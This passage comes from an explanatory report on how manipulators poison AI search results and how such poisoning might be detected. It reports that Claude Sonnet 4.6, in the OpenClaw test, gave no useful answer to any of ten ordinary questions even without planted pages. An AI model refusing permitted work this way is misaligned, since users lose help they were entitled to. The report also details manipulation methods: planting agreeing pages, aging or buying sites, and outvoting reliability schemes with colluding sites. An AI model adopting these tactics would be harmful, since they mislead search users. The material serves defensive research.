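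| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

The combined condition was more effective than apparent agreement in nine of the 13 models, equally effective in two and less effective in two. It should have been the easiest to detect, because its citations lead back to a single page, but most of the models apparently treated a chain of citations as extra support.

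In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied the number of planted pages. When the pages looked like different sources that agreed, success rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page up to three times made little difference, and neither did moving the pages up or down the results. So the model discounted obvious duplicates but treated pages that looked different as separate sources. The extra pages also added new types of publisher, which may explain part of the increase. Khurana and colleagues cite another study in which repetition by less credible sources did sway models, so duplicates may not always be harmless.

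Failed attacks could still affect the answer. In the combined condition, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the brand moved towards the manipulator's position by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two most robust models avoided the planted claims in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others, a rough check of whether sources are independent. GPT-5.4 mini searched less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. That would help less with subjects too recent to be in its training data.

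A smaller test on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, supports this reading. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini which add-on to install for each of ten tasks. When three planted pages agreed on an add-on that didn't exist, GPT recommended it all ten times and Claude never did. But Claude was also too suspicious. With no planted pages, it gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of an add-on for it.

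Instructions to examine and compare sources helped somewhat, lowering Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate from 31.4% to 24.6% and MiniMax's from 17.4% to 6.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that instructions can't replace software that traces where claims come from and checks whether the sources are independent.

One weakness of SearchGEO is that GPT-5.4 mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. GPT-5.4 mini's judgements matched Claude Opus 4.7's on every answer in a sample the researchers checked, so a large bias in the judging is unlikely.

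### The Pravda network

The best-known real case of mass repetition is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it launched in April 2022 and grew to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, often in translation, and they put out 3.6 million articles in 2024.

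In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). According to infoDOCKET (2025), NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false narratives in three styles: innocent, leading and malign. Of the ten chatbots, which gave 450 answers in total, seven cited Pravda articles directly.

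Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Other audits used broader or narrower sets of questions. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

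| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, in three styles | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | General, biased and malicious questions about the war | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, with two Pravda links in all |
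| NPR, July 2026 | Recent state propaganda, in neutral and leading forms | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |

These figures measure different things, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to rebut it and can repeat a claim without endorsing it. In GDI's audit, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

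The wording of the questions also matters. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-attributed sources, compared with 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer followed by an explanation and a list of sources, which may have encouraged the chatbots to check the claim.

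Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure claims and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. The last objection seems to conflict with the breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which lists the 48.2% of answers that debunked the claim separately from the 33.5% that repeated it. On the unpublished questions, NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says researchers can ask for examples to test for themselves.

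### Manipulation or missing coverage

NewsGuard blamed its results on a deliberate effort to influence AI, often called LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues think a lack of reliable coverage is a better explanation. If no reliable page covers a topic, a chatbot that searches for it can find only unreliable ones. In their audit, all 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, never led to a Pravda citation. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers, so the choice of chatbot mattered too.

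This is good evidence that missing coverage matters, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, which would work best on questions that no reliable source has answered. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But a network that republishes so broadly will already have pages on many of those questions without having to look for them.

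The two explanations are closer than the argument suggests. NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, argues that missing coverage is the cause in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

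If the problem were only the number of propaganda pages, counting the whole network as one source would largely solve it. But on a topic without reliable coverage, that source would still be the only one. GDI instead tested an exclusion list of 191 propaganda sites. The list removed almost all of them from Claude's search results, but Claude agreed with the claim about as often as it did without the list. The comparison covered only 34 questions, too few to establish whether exclusion reduces agreement.

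### Checking whether sources are independent

An independence check would group pages that seem to share an origin and count each group once. Five kinds of evidence could connect them, and each has innocent explanations:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Honest pages that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Copies, translations and light rewrites | Newspapers that print the same news agency report |
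| Ownership | One owner or funder behind several sites | Local papers that belong to one chain |
| Hosting | Sites that somebody set up together | Unrelated customers of a large hosting company |
| Timing | Many pages published in a burst | Coverage of breaking news |
| Original source | Reports that all depend on one statement | Coverage of a press conference |

Checking for shared text would catch much of the Pravda network if the software compared pages across languages. It would also help detect copies on sites that seem unconnected to Russia. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. ChatGPT listed it beside verified sources on the same subject, and a filter that looked only at the web address would have missed the connection to RT. But text is the easiest of the five to disguise, since a language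 model can write any number of versions of the same story.

Publication timing and ownership would have helped identify a fake American think tank described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. Its website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm had created the site, and the Israeli government had paid the firm through subcontracts. Software could have detected the burst of reports immediately, but it took a researcher to trace the funding. The operator could also have avoided the burst by spreading the reports over a year.

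Some manipulators already plan to use several kinds of site. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the company planned to influence search engines and chatbots with news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites that resembled Wikipedia. One project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The mix of sites resembles SearchGEO's apparent agreement, although the documents don't show whether the plan worked. Independence checks would probably be most useful against an operation like this, because every link between the sites makes the others easier to find.

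Tracing a claim to its original source is the most informative check, and the one least easily defeated by changing a page's wording or web host. GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. In one answer, Mistral stated that it had. Claude repeated the Russian claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting Russia's defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. A filter that counted pages would have counted several reports, but Claude traced them to one source. Models don't trace sources consistently. Asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes stated the claim as fact, sometimes attributed it to the ministry with or without a warning, and sometimes didn't repeat it.

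Grouping needn't be all or nothing. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent sources that *n* related ones are worth:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If *ρ* is 0.5, Pravda's 150 sites are worth just under two independent sources, and no number of further sites would bring the total above two. An operator could only estimate *ρ* roughly from the five kinds of evidence. Even so, a rough estimate would be better than treating *ρ* as zero, which is what simply counting pages does.

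The check would sometimes treat honest publishers as less independent than they are. Two newspapers in the same chain may send their own reporters to the same trial, and two that print the same agency report may each add their own interviews. Grouping sources separately for each claim therefore works better than grouping whole sites, although it takes more computing for every question.

An AI search system also can't require other pages to agree with a page before using it, because a newspaper that breaks a story is at first the only source for it, and may remain the only one. The system could still use the report, as long as it told the user that nobody else had confirmed it.

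## Record of accuracy and corrections

When only one newspaper has a story, an AI search system has no second source to compare it with. The newspaper's past accuracy is then some of the best evidence about whether the story is true. A manipulator can't simply write a good accuracy record, because it depends on what other people find when they check the site's articles.

### What counts as a bad record

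NewsGuard gives its largest block of points to sites that don't publish false or egregiously misleading content "at a significant level". An analyst decides whether a visitor risks being significantly misled on important topics, with no set number or percentage of falsehoods as a threshold. Factual claims in opinion pieces count as well as those in news. Past falsehoods matter less if the site has stopped publishing them in recent months, unless it still features them, for example on a topic page. A site can also pass despite major mistakes if it generally corrects them quickly and openly.

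Media Bias/Fact Check gives a source one penalty point for each failed fact check or documented case of misinformation, up to ten. It counts only uncorrected errors from the past five years. A source that promotes conspiracy theories or pseudoscience gets at least five points.

Both approaches are awkward for very large sites. Nieman Lab published a statement in which NewsGuard explained why it had reversed its failing rating of the Daily Mail's website. A Daily Mail executive had told NewsGuard that the site published 144,000 articles in a year. NewsGuard still rejected using a fixed error rate, but agreed that volume deserved some consideration. At that volume, an error rate of 1% would mean about four false articles a day. But ten uncorrected failures would earn MBFC's worst mark for fact checks, though they would be only 0.007% of a year's articles.

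Both schemes also depend on somebody noticing the falsehood. At NewsGuard, people make every judgement, and software flags content that may repeat a false claim they have already catalogued. MBFC rarely checks facts itself and relies mainly on outside fact-checkers. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counts 437 active fact-checking projects, down from 464 in 2024, and they can't cover every town council or dietary supplement. If neither the fact-checkers nor MBFC's own reviewers find a site's falsehoods about such subjects, MBFC gives the site the same mark as one that was right.

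### Corrections made and corrections promised

A published correction names a particular error that a reader can check, unlike a corrections policy, which is only a promise. A site normally passes NewsGuard's corrections criterion if it publishes at least one correction a year and did so in past years too. A written policy is neither required nor sufficient. A site can fail if it silently edits its mistakes, or if it corrects small errors while leaving serious falsehoods online. An expert interviewed in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* considers an ignored policy worse than none, because readers can then hold the newsroom to a promise it isn't keeping.

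Even professional fact-checkers publish few corrections. *Beyond compliance*, a July 2026 study, covered 62 European fact-checking organisations that had to follow a corrections standard. Of these, 37 had published fewer than ten corrections or none. In an older study that the researcher Scott Maier described for the Nieman Foundation, ten daily newspapers left 97% of reported factual errors uncorrected.

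A lack of corrections is weak evidence that a site is dishonest. When NewsGuard rated news outlets in Pennsylvania, 99% passed the criterion on false content but only 57% passed the one on corrections. A small newspaper may have made few errors, or its readers may not have reported them.

Publishing corrections is also weak evidence of honesty, since a manipulator can correct a misspelt name once a year. A bigger problem is that MBFC's methodology mentions no deadline for corrections. A site could publish a false story about a candidate, leave it up until polling day and correct it the next morning, clearing its record after the story had influenced voters. An operator that kept its own records could measure how long each serious falsehood stayed online.

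A correction also doesn't reach copies of the error on other sites. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a search of web text for passages in EU law that the EU had officially corrected. The erroneous passage was still in circulation for at least 124 of 1,764 corrections, or about 116 after a further check. For 113 of the original 124, the copies were outside EU websites. An AI search system that retrieved one of these copies could repeat the error.

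### What a good record costs to build

The main argument for this criterion is that a manipulator has to publish accurate articles for the whole period that raters review, and then risks that record with every falsehood. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a similar problem, in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In the model, people become credible by consistently providing accurate information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting their reputation.

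A manipulator who plants a falsehood stands to gain *G*, but has a probability *p* of being exposed and losing a record worth *V* in future use. The manipulator has a reason to hold back as long as the expected loss, *pV*, is greater than *G*. A longer record raises *V*, but a site built for an election has almost no future use left on the day before the vote, so the criterion gives the least protection when a falsehood may do the most damage.

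Building a record of accuracy can also take less work than it sounds. An automated site like the one that the 404 Media journalist bought can rewrite dozens of articles a day, and a faithful rewrite of an accurate article is accurate too. The manipulator mainly has to wait for the site to age, but can age hundreds of sites at once, or buy an established site and skip the wait. NewsGuard's criterion on responsible reporting offers some protection against such rewriting, because a site can fail it by routinely republishing other people's work without credit.

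The first exposed falsehood may also do little damage to a site's rating. Under MBFC's weights, a source with otherwise perfect marks goes from 0 to 0.4 after one failed fact check, which lowers its label from "Very High" to "High". It keeps that label until a fifth failure takes it to 2.0, or "Mostly Factual". NewsGuard also tolerates occasional false claims that don't put visitors at significant risk of being misled. Honest newspapers need this tolerance because they all make mistakes, but it also lets a manipulator publish several falsehoods and keep a good rating.

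### Five false articles in a hundred

A manipulator who cares about only one subject can be accurate about everything else. Suppose a local news site publishes 100 articles in a year. Ten are about a proposed waste incinerator, and five of those contain false claims, which the developer wants AI search to repeat.

| Subject | Articles | False | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incinerator | 10 | 5 | 50% |
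| Everything else | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Whole site | 100 | 5 | 95% |

A site-level score of 95% looks respectable, but for a question about the incinerator the site is no better than a coin toss. A rater who reads a small sample will probably miss the problem. If MBFC's reviewers read only the required minimum of five full stories and chose them at random, the chance of missing every false one would be

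95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 × 91/96 ≈ 0.77.

If MBFC's reviewers took all five from the incinerator coverage, the chance would be 1 in 252. They can read more than the minimum and search for patterns, so they may do better than this. A NewsGuard analyst would first have to find the five articles, but one who did might fail the site despite the 95%, because NewsGuard asks how badly visitors could be misled on important topics.

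An operator could instead score the site separately on each subject, so that it kept its good score for questions about football and lost it for questions about the incinerator. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent. It scored 761,495 citations from AI search using a table of subjects and types of publication, so that a personal blog could be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. By this measure, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, and for most models the rate nearly doubled in high-stakes subjects. But the table scores types of publication, and scoring an individual site by subject would require people to check its articles on each subject.

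Subject scores are also based on fewer articles. Using the ten incinerator articles to estimate the site's future accuracy on the subject gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. The operator also has to decide how broad a subject is. If it grouped the incinerator articles with 40 accurate articles about shops under "local business", the score would be 90%. Under a narrow definition, the manipulator could reach the same 90% by publishing another 40 accurate articles about the incinerator. That takes more work than reporting football results, and it puts accurate information about the incinerator on the web.

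### Sites with no record

A new site has no history of falsehoods, and the rating schemes partly treat this as a good history. NewsGuard lets a site under a year old pass the corrections criterion without any corrections if the analyst finds no clearly false claims. On MBFC's scale, a new site with no failed fact checks gets a perfect 0, the same score as an old site with none. These rules are fair to honest newcomers, but an operator needs to know how much evidence supports a score.

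If checkers read *n* articles chosen at random and find nothing false, the true share of false articles could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is 15% after 20 articles and 1% after 300. An operator could rank sites by this limit instead of the observed error rate. A new site would then start near the bottom and rise as checkers read more of its articles and found few errors.

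The drawback is that a site can rise only if somebody checks it. According to Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), NewsGuard chooses most of its sites by web traffic. An honest specialist site with few visitors could stay near the bottom for years.

### How long a rating takes to change

Lühring and colleagues followed NewsGuard's ratings from March 2019 to September 2024. On average, NewsGuard reviewed a source every 249 days, and a source's score changed about every 570 days. Many sites don't change much, so infrequent score changes aren't a fault in themselves. But if reviews came at regular intervals and a site started publishing falsehoods at a random time between two of them, the next review would be about 125 days away on average. By contrast, most AI search systems in Liu and colleagues' experiment cited planted posts within a week.

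NewsGuard sometimes reviews a site ahead of schedule. Its *Updates to Ratings* lists events that prompt an immediate review, including a change of owner, a high-profile error and the launch of a new domain with the same content. NewsGuard also acts if a previously reliable site appears in its alerts about common false narratives. A little-noticed falsehood about an incinerator would probably not prompt an early review. Waiting for the publisher's comment adds to the delay.

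When a rating changes, a cut-off can make the effect abrupt. Lühring and colleagues measured how often politicians linked to sites that scored below 60. For the German far-right party AfD, the share of such links roughly doubled in the 2024 data, almost entirely because the tabloid Bild's website had fallen below 60. A filter with the same cut-off would have gone from accepting every Bild article to rejecting every one.

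An operator could respond faster by lowering a site's score on one subject as soon as a fact-checker documents a serious falsehood, then reversing or confirming the reduction after a full review. It would have to accept reports only from fact-checkers it trusted, because manipulators could otherwise use false complaints to suppress honest newspapers.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Software could avoid much of the delay by estimating reliability without human checks. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, RA-RAG, that does this by comparing sources' answers to the same questions.

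RA-RAG first has a language model answer a set of questions using one source at a time. Every source starts with the same weight. For each question, the system adds up the weights of the sources behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. It then calculates *wᵢ*, the share of source *i*'s answers that match the winning ones, and gives the source a new weight:

*vᵢ* = *N* × *wᵢ* − 1,

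where *N* is the number of sources. With nine sources, one that always agrees with the winning answer gets a weight of 8, one that agrees a third of the time gets 2, and one that agrees a ninth of the time gets 0. The system votes again with the new weights and repeats the process until the estimates settle. To answer a user's question, it retrieves documents from a few reliable and relevant sources and takes a weighted vote.

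Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries. When seven of the nine sources were unreliable, it answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for an unweighted majority vote. A vote can succeed with so many bad sources because the researchers created each source independently. The wrong answers were therefore scattered, while the good sources tended to agree. The experiment didn't test sites run by a single manipulator, which would all give the same wrong answer.

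### When the unreliable sources agree

Suppose five sources, A to E, answer 100 questions. A and B are always right. C, D and E belong to one manipulator, who has them answer 95 questions correctly and give the same false answers to the other five, all about the incinerator.

With equal weights, the false answer wins each of those five questions by three votes to two. C, D and E agreed with every winning answer, so each gets a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. A and B agreed with 95% and get 3.75 each. In the next round the false answer wins by 12 to 7.5, and further rounds change nothing, so RA-RAG rates the manipulator's sites as more reliable than the honest ones.

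An outside check can help. Suppose fact-checkers have found A reliable, so the operator starts by treating A's answers as correct instead of weighting every source equally. C, D and E match A on 95% of the questions, so each gets a weight of 3.75. Together they still outvote A and B, by 11.25 to 8, because their accuracy on other subjects keeps their weights high despite the five falsehoods.

The result changes if the operator also estimates reliability by subject. If ten of the questions are about the incinerator, and C, D and E match A on only half of these, they get 1.5 each and together lose 8 to 4.5.

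| Starting point | Weights from all 100 questions | Weights from the 10 incinerator questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | False answer wins, 12 to 7.5 | False answer wins, 12 to 3 |
| A's answers | False answer wins, 11.25 to 8 | True answer wins, 8 to 4.5 |

Without the outside check, scoring by subject makes things worse, because A and B then disagree with the winning answer half the time.

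Enough colluding sites could defeat even the successful combination. With five instead of three, the false answer would win 12.5 to 12. The operator could prevent this by counting connected sites as one source, or by never letting unchecked sources outvote a checked one.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use search rank as the outside evidence. Their system answers the question from each page separately, then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The researchers prove that planted pages are very unlikely to be kept if they make up at most a fifth of a large set of results and the system rarely misjudges contradictions. In the example above, the manipulator owns three of the five sources, C, D and E, so the system would keep them whatever their rank.

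*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that starts with a small set of human judgements and uses the relations between documents to extend trust to others. The experiments used artificially generated contradictions, so they don't show how well the method would handle sites that had spent years building a good record.

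Because human checks take a lot of work, it matters which answers people check. In the example, checking a single disputed answer about the incinerator would give people reason to distrust C, D and E, but checking all 95 questions on which the five sources agree would not.

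## Reputation, links and borrowed standing

Checking a site's articles takes so much work that most sites will never be checked. It is quicker to find out what other people think of the site. Most of that evidence is outside the owner's control, which should make it hard to fake. But a manipulator may be able to buy an existing reputation, or publish under somebody else's.

### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

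Professional fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar site tend to leave it almost at once and search for what others have written about it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites, and compared their methods. All participants could search the web.

In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional body of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's site has an official-looking logo, and its article has an abstract and a list of references.

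All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students chose the College. Seven historians commented on the references in the College's article, and most of them took these as a reason to trust it. Many of the references were to real journals, but the list also included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs.

In another task, participants assessed minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. Its "About" page named the Employment Policies Institute, supposedly a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither website disclosed this.

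| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for conclusions about the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The times exclude people who never left the page or never found the firm. Fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before judging minimumwage.com. One spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name and reading on Wikipedia about the split.

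This was a small study, and both misleading sites already had well-known critics. Journalists had investigated Berman and Company, so searchers had something to find. A search for a site registered last week would probably find nothing.

A search can also lead back to the site itself. One historian searched for minimumwage.com but typed a space in the middle of the name, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site. A manipulator could do this deliberately by publishing enough favourable pages about a site to fill the search results for its name.

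### Automating lateral reading

ChatGPT's searches return about 43 addresses per prompt, so visiting six other sites for each address would mean reading about 260 more pages to answer one question. An operator could avoid most of this reading by researching each publisher once and storing the result.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested how well software can do the research. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes how teams built systems that read a news article and wrote ten questions a reader should ask before trusting it. The test used 50 articles from 43 outlets, and human assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent).

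The best of the 19 entries used GPT-4o and averaged 2.8, just below the grade for "very good". GPT-4 averaged 1.9 when the organisers gave it only the assessors' instructions, and 2.1 when they added examples. In a second task, systems searched 87 million web pages for answers to some of the questions. Many did this well, and the organisers concluded that finding documents was not the main difficulty.

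Zhang's *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the models' lists of questions were less varied than those of human experts and overlapped little with them. Grading questions one at a time missed this problem, because a list of sensible questions about an article can still leave out the one that would change a reader's mind.

The organisers therefore changed the test, as they explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke. For each of 30 articles, three assessors did their own research, which could take several hours, and wrote down what a reader needed to know. One assessor merged the results into a list of questions worth 4, 2 or 1 points. A system's score for an article was

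Σ *wⱼsⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*,

where *wⱼ* is the number of points for the experts' question *j*. The value of *sⱼ* is 1 if the system asked a very similar question, 0.5 if it asked a fairly similar one and 0 if it did neither.

Perplexity's Deep Research got the highest average, 0.354, though its lead over the next four entries wasn't statistically significant. ChatGPT's equivalent got 0.231, despite having the same instructions as the assessors. These scores probably understate the systems' performance. The organisers used software to remove questions that covered two things at once, and in a check it wrongly flagged about 12% of acceptable questions. If the software removed a system's closest match to an expert's question, the system got no credit for that question, even if it had produced another good one. The systems date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

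The low scores matter less for a search filter. Many of the experts' questions were about a particular article, but an operator rating publishers can ask the same few questions about each one. The operator needs to know who owns the site, what independent sources have reported about it and whether anyone has caught it inventing things. Software can already find the answers fairly well when they exist.

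But the answers may be less independent than they look. For a Verge article about Epic Games suing Apple, one of the four-point questions was "What is The Verge?" The experts' answers named the site's owner, then gave its bias, credibility and fact-check record according to Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). A filter that combined MBFC's score with such a background report would count MBFC's opinion twice.

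### Links as votes

Search engines automated a crude form of lateral reading long before language models existed. PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the 1990s, treats a link to a page as a vote for it, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. The score of page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *α*)/*N* + *α* Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *α* is usually 0.85.

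The first term gives every page a small score just for existing, so a manipulator can manufacture votes. If they create *m* pages that nobody links to, and each has a single link to *p*, the score of *p* becomes

(0.15/*N*) × (1 + 0.85*m*).

With 1,000 such pages, *p* scores 851 times as much as a page with no links to it.

TrustRank, which researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed in 2004, takes away these free votes. People first check a small set of sites by hand, called the seed set. Trust then spreads outward from the seeds through their links:

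*T*(*p*) = (1 − *α*)*d*(*p*) + *α* Σ *T*(*q*)/*L*(*q*).

Here *d*(*p*) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if *p* is a seed, and 0 if it isn't. The manipulator's 1,000 pages now have no trust to pass on unless a trusted site links to one of them.

Trust also decreases with each link it passes through. If a newspaper with a trust score of 0.01 links to 50 sites, each receives 0.85 × 0.01/50, or 0.00017. If one of those sites links to ten others, each of the ten receives about 0.000014 from it.

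Under TrustRank, a manipulator gains more from one link on a trusted site than from thousands of links on their own sites. Getting one is harder, but they could pay for an article, or invent an expert and persuade a journalist to link to the expert's website. Even a link from a newspaper that is exposing them could help, because the formula counts critical links the same as favorable ones. A language model could read the sentence around each link and discard the critical links.

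Honest sites far from the seeds also score poorly. A weekly paper in a minority language may have no links from any national newspaper, while a lifestyle site with a marketing budget has dozens. Adding seeds in more countries and languages would help, but people would have to check each one repeatedly.

Shen and colleagues, whose defence favours higher-ranked pages, suggest PageRank as one possible source of reliability weights. They argue that manipulators struggle to reach the top of search results because search engines have fought SEO abuse for more than two decades. Their example is a search for the best-selling sedan in the United States. The argument is good for such questions, where many established sites compete for each position, but much weaker for topics hardly anyone has written about, like those Guerra and colleagues chose, where a page can rank first because it has no competition.

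### Age, traffic and membership

Links are one of several outside signals that software can collect. The table gives rough answers to the questions about cost:

| Signal | How a manipulator could get it | Time needed | Reusable on many sites? | Loss if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many links | Create sites that link to each other | Days to weeks | Yes | Little |
| Links from trusted sites | Buy them, or deceive a journalist | Weeks to months | Partly, through the same seller | The links, if anyone removes them |
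| Old domain | Wait, or buy one | Years, or a day | No | The price of the domain |
| High traffic | Buy advertising or fake visits | Days to weeks | Partly | Little |
| Encyclopaedia entry | Get enough press coverage to satisfy editors | Months | No | The entry, or an unflattering rewrite |
| Membership of a press association | Persuade the association, or invent one | Weeks to months | Yes, if invented | The membership |

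An honest newspaper easily acquires age and traffic through its normal work. But they protect a filter only if a site can't pass without them, as Allagan and colleagues' phishing test showed.

AI search already seems to favour high-traffic sites, since the domains chatbots cite rank higher in Tranco's popularity list than the ones their searches return. Amani and colleagues found that the difference was especially clear for the 5% or so, or less, of cited addresses that the model supplied without finding them in the search results. So the models have probably learned which sites are prominent. The study didn't test whether popular sites also had better pages on the subject, which could explain part of the preference.

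The search results were also concentrated. In the donated conversations, ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Giving extra weight to traffic would therefore increase this concentration and disadvantage small specialist sites. It would also favor Reddit and YouTube, where manipulators can post.

A reputable site can't benefit from any of these weights if the system can't read it. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research that found reputable news sites were more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' crawlers, so on some subjects the best sources may be missing before ranking begins.

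The contents of an encyclopaedia entry are more useful than the fact that it exists. A fact-checker learned what kind of organisation the American College of Pediatricians was from its Wikipedia entry. Software that gave the College credit for having an entry would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Membership is easier for software to check. A publisher can put a file called trust.txt on its site naming the associations it belongs to, and an association can publish one listing its members. Software can then confirm a publisher's claim by checking it against the association's list. About 3,000 publishers took part as of 2024, and the participants include the Associated Press and the Florida Press Association.

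The format was partly meant to separate real local newspapers from partisan lookalikes. It can do this only if someone decides which associations count, since the owner of 50 lookalikes could found an association and admit all of them. With so few participants, a missing file is very weak evidence against a site.

### Registration and hosting records

Every site has technical records, such as its domain registration date, hosting company and type of security certificate. These exist before the site publishes anything, so they could help assess new sites that have no links, traffic or ratings.

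Predictions from such records would produce many false alarms, because most sites aren't run by manipulators. Suppose a filter examines 10,000 unrated sites, of which 200 are unreliable, and its classifier catches 90% of the unreliable sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 unreliable sites and 490 reliable ones, so most of the flagged sites would be reliable.

A classifier like this could help decide which sites people should check first, but it would be a poor reason to exclude a site. Its accuracy would probably fall once manipulators knew about it, because changing hosting companies costs little and a manipulator can copy whatever arrangement is common among local newspapers.

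### Posting on sites that AI search already cites

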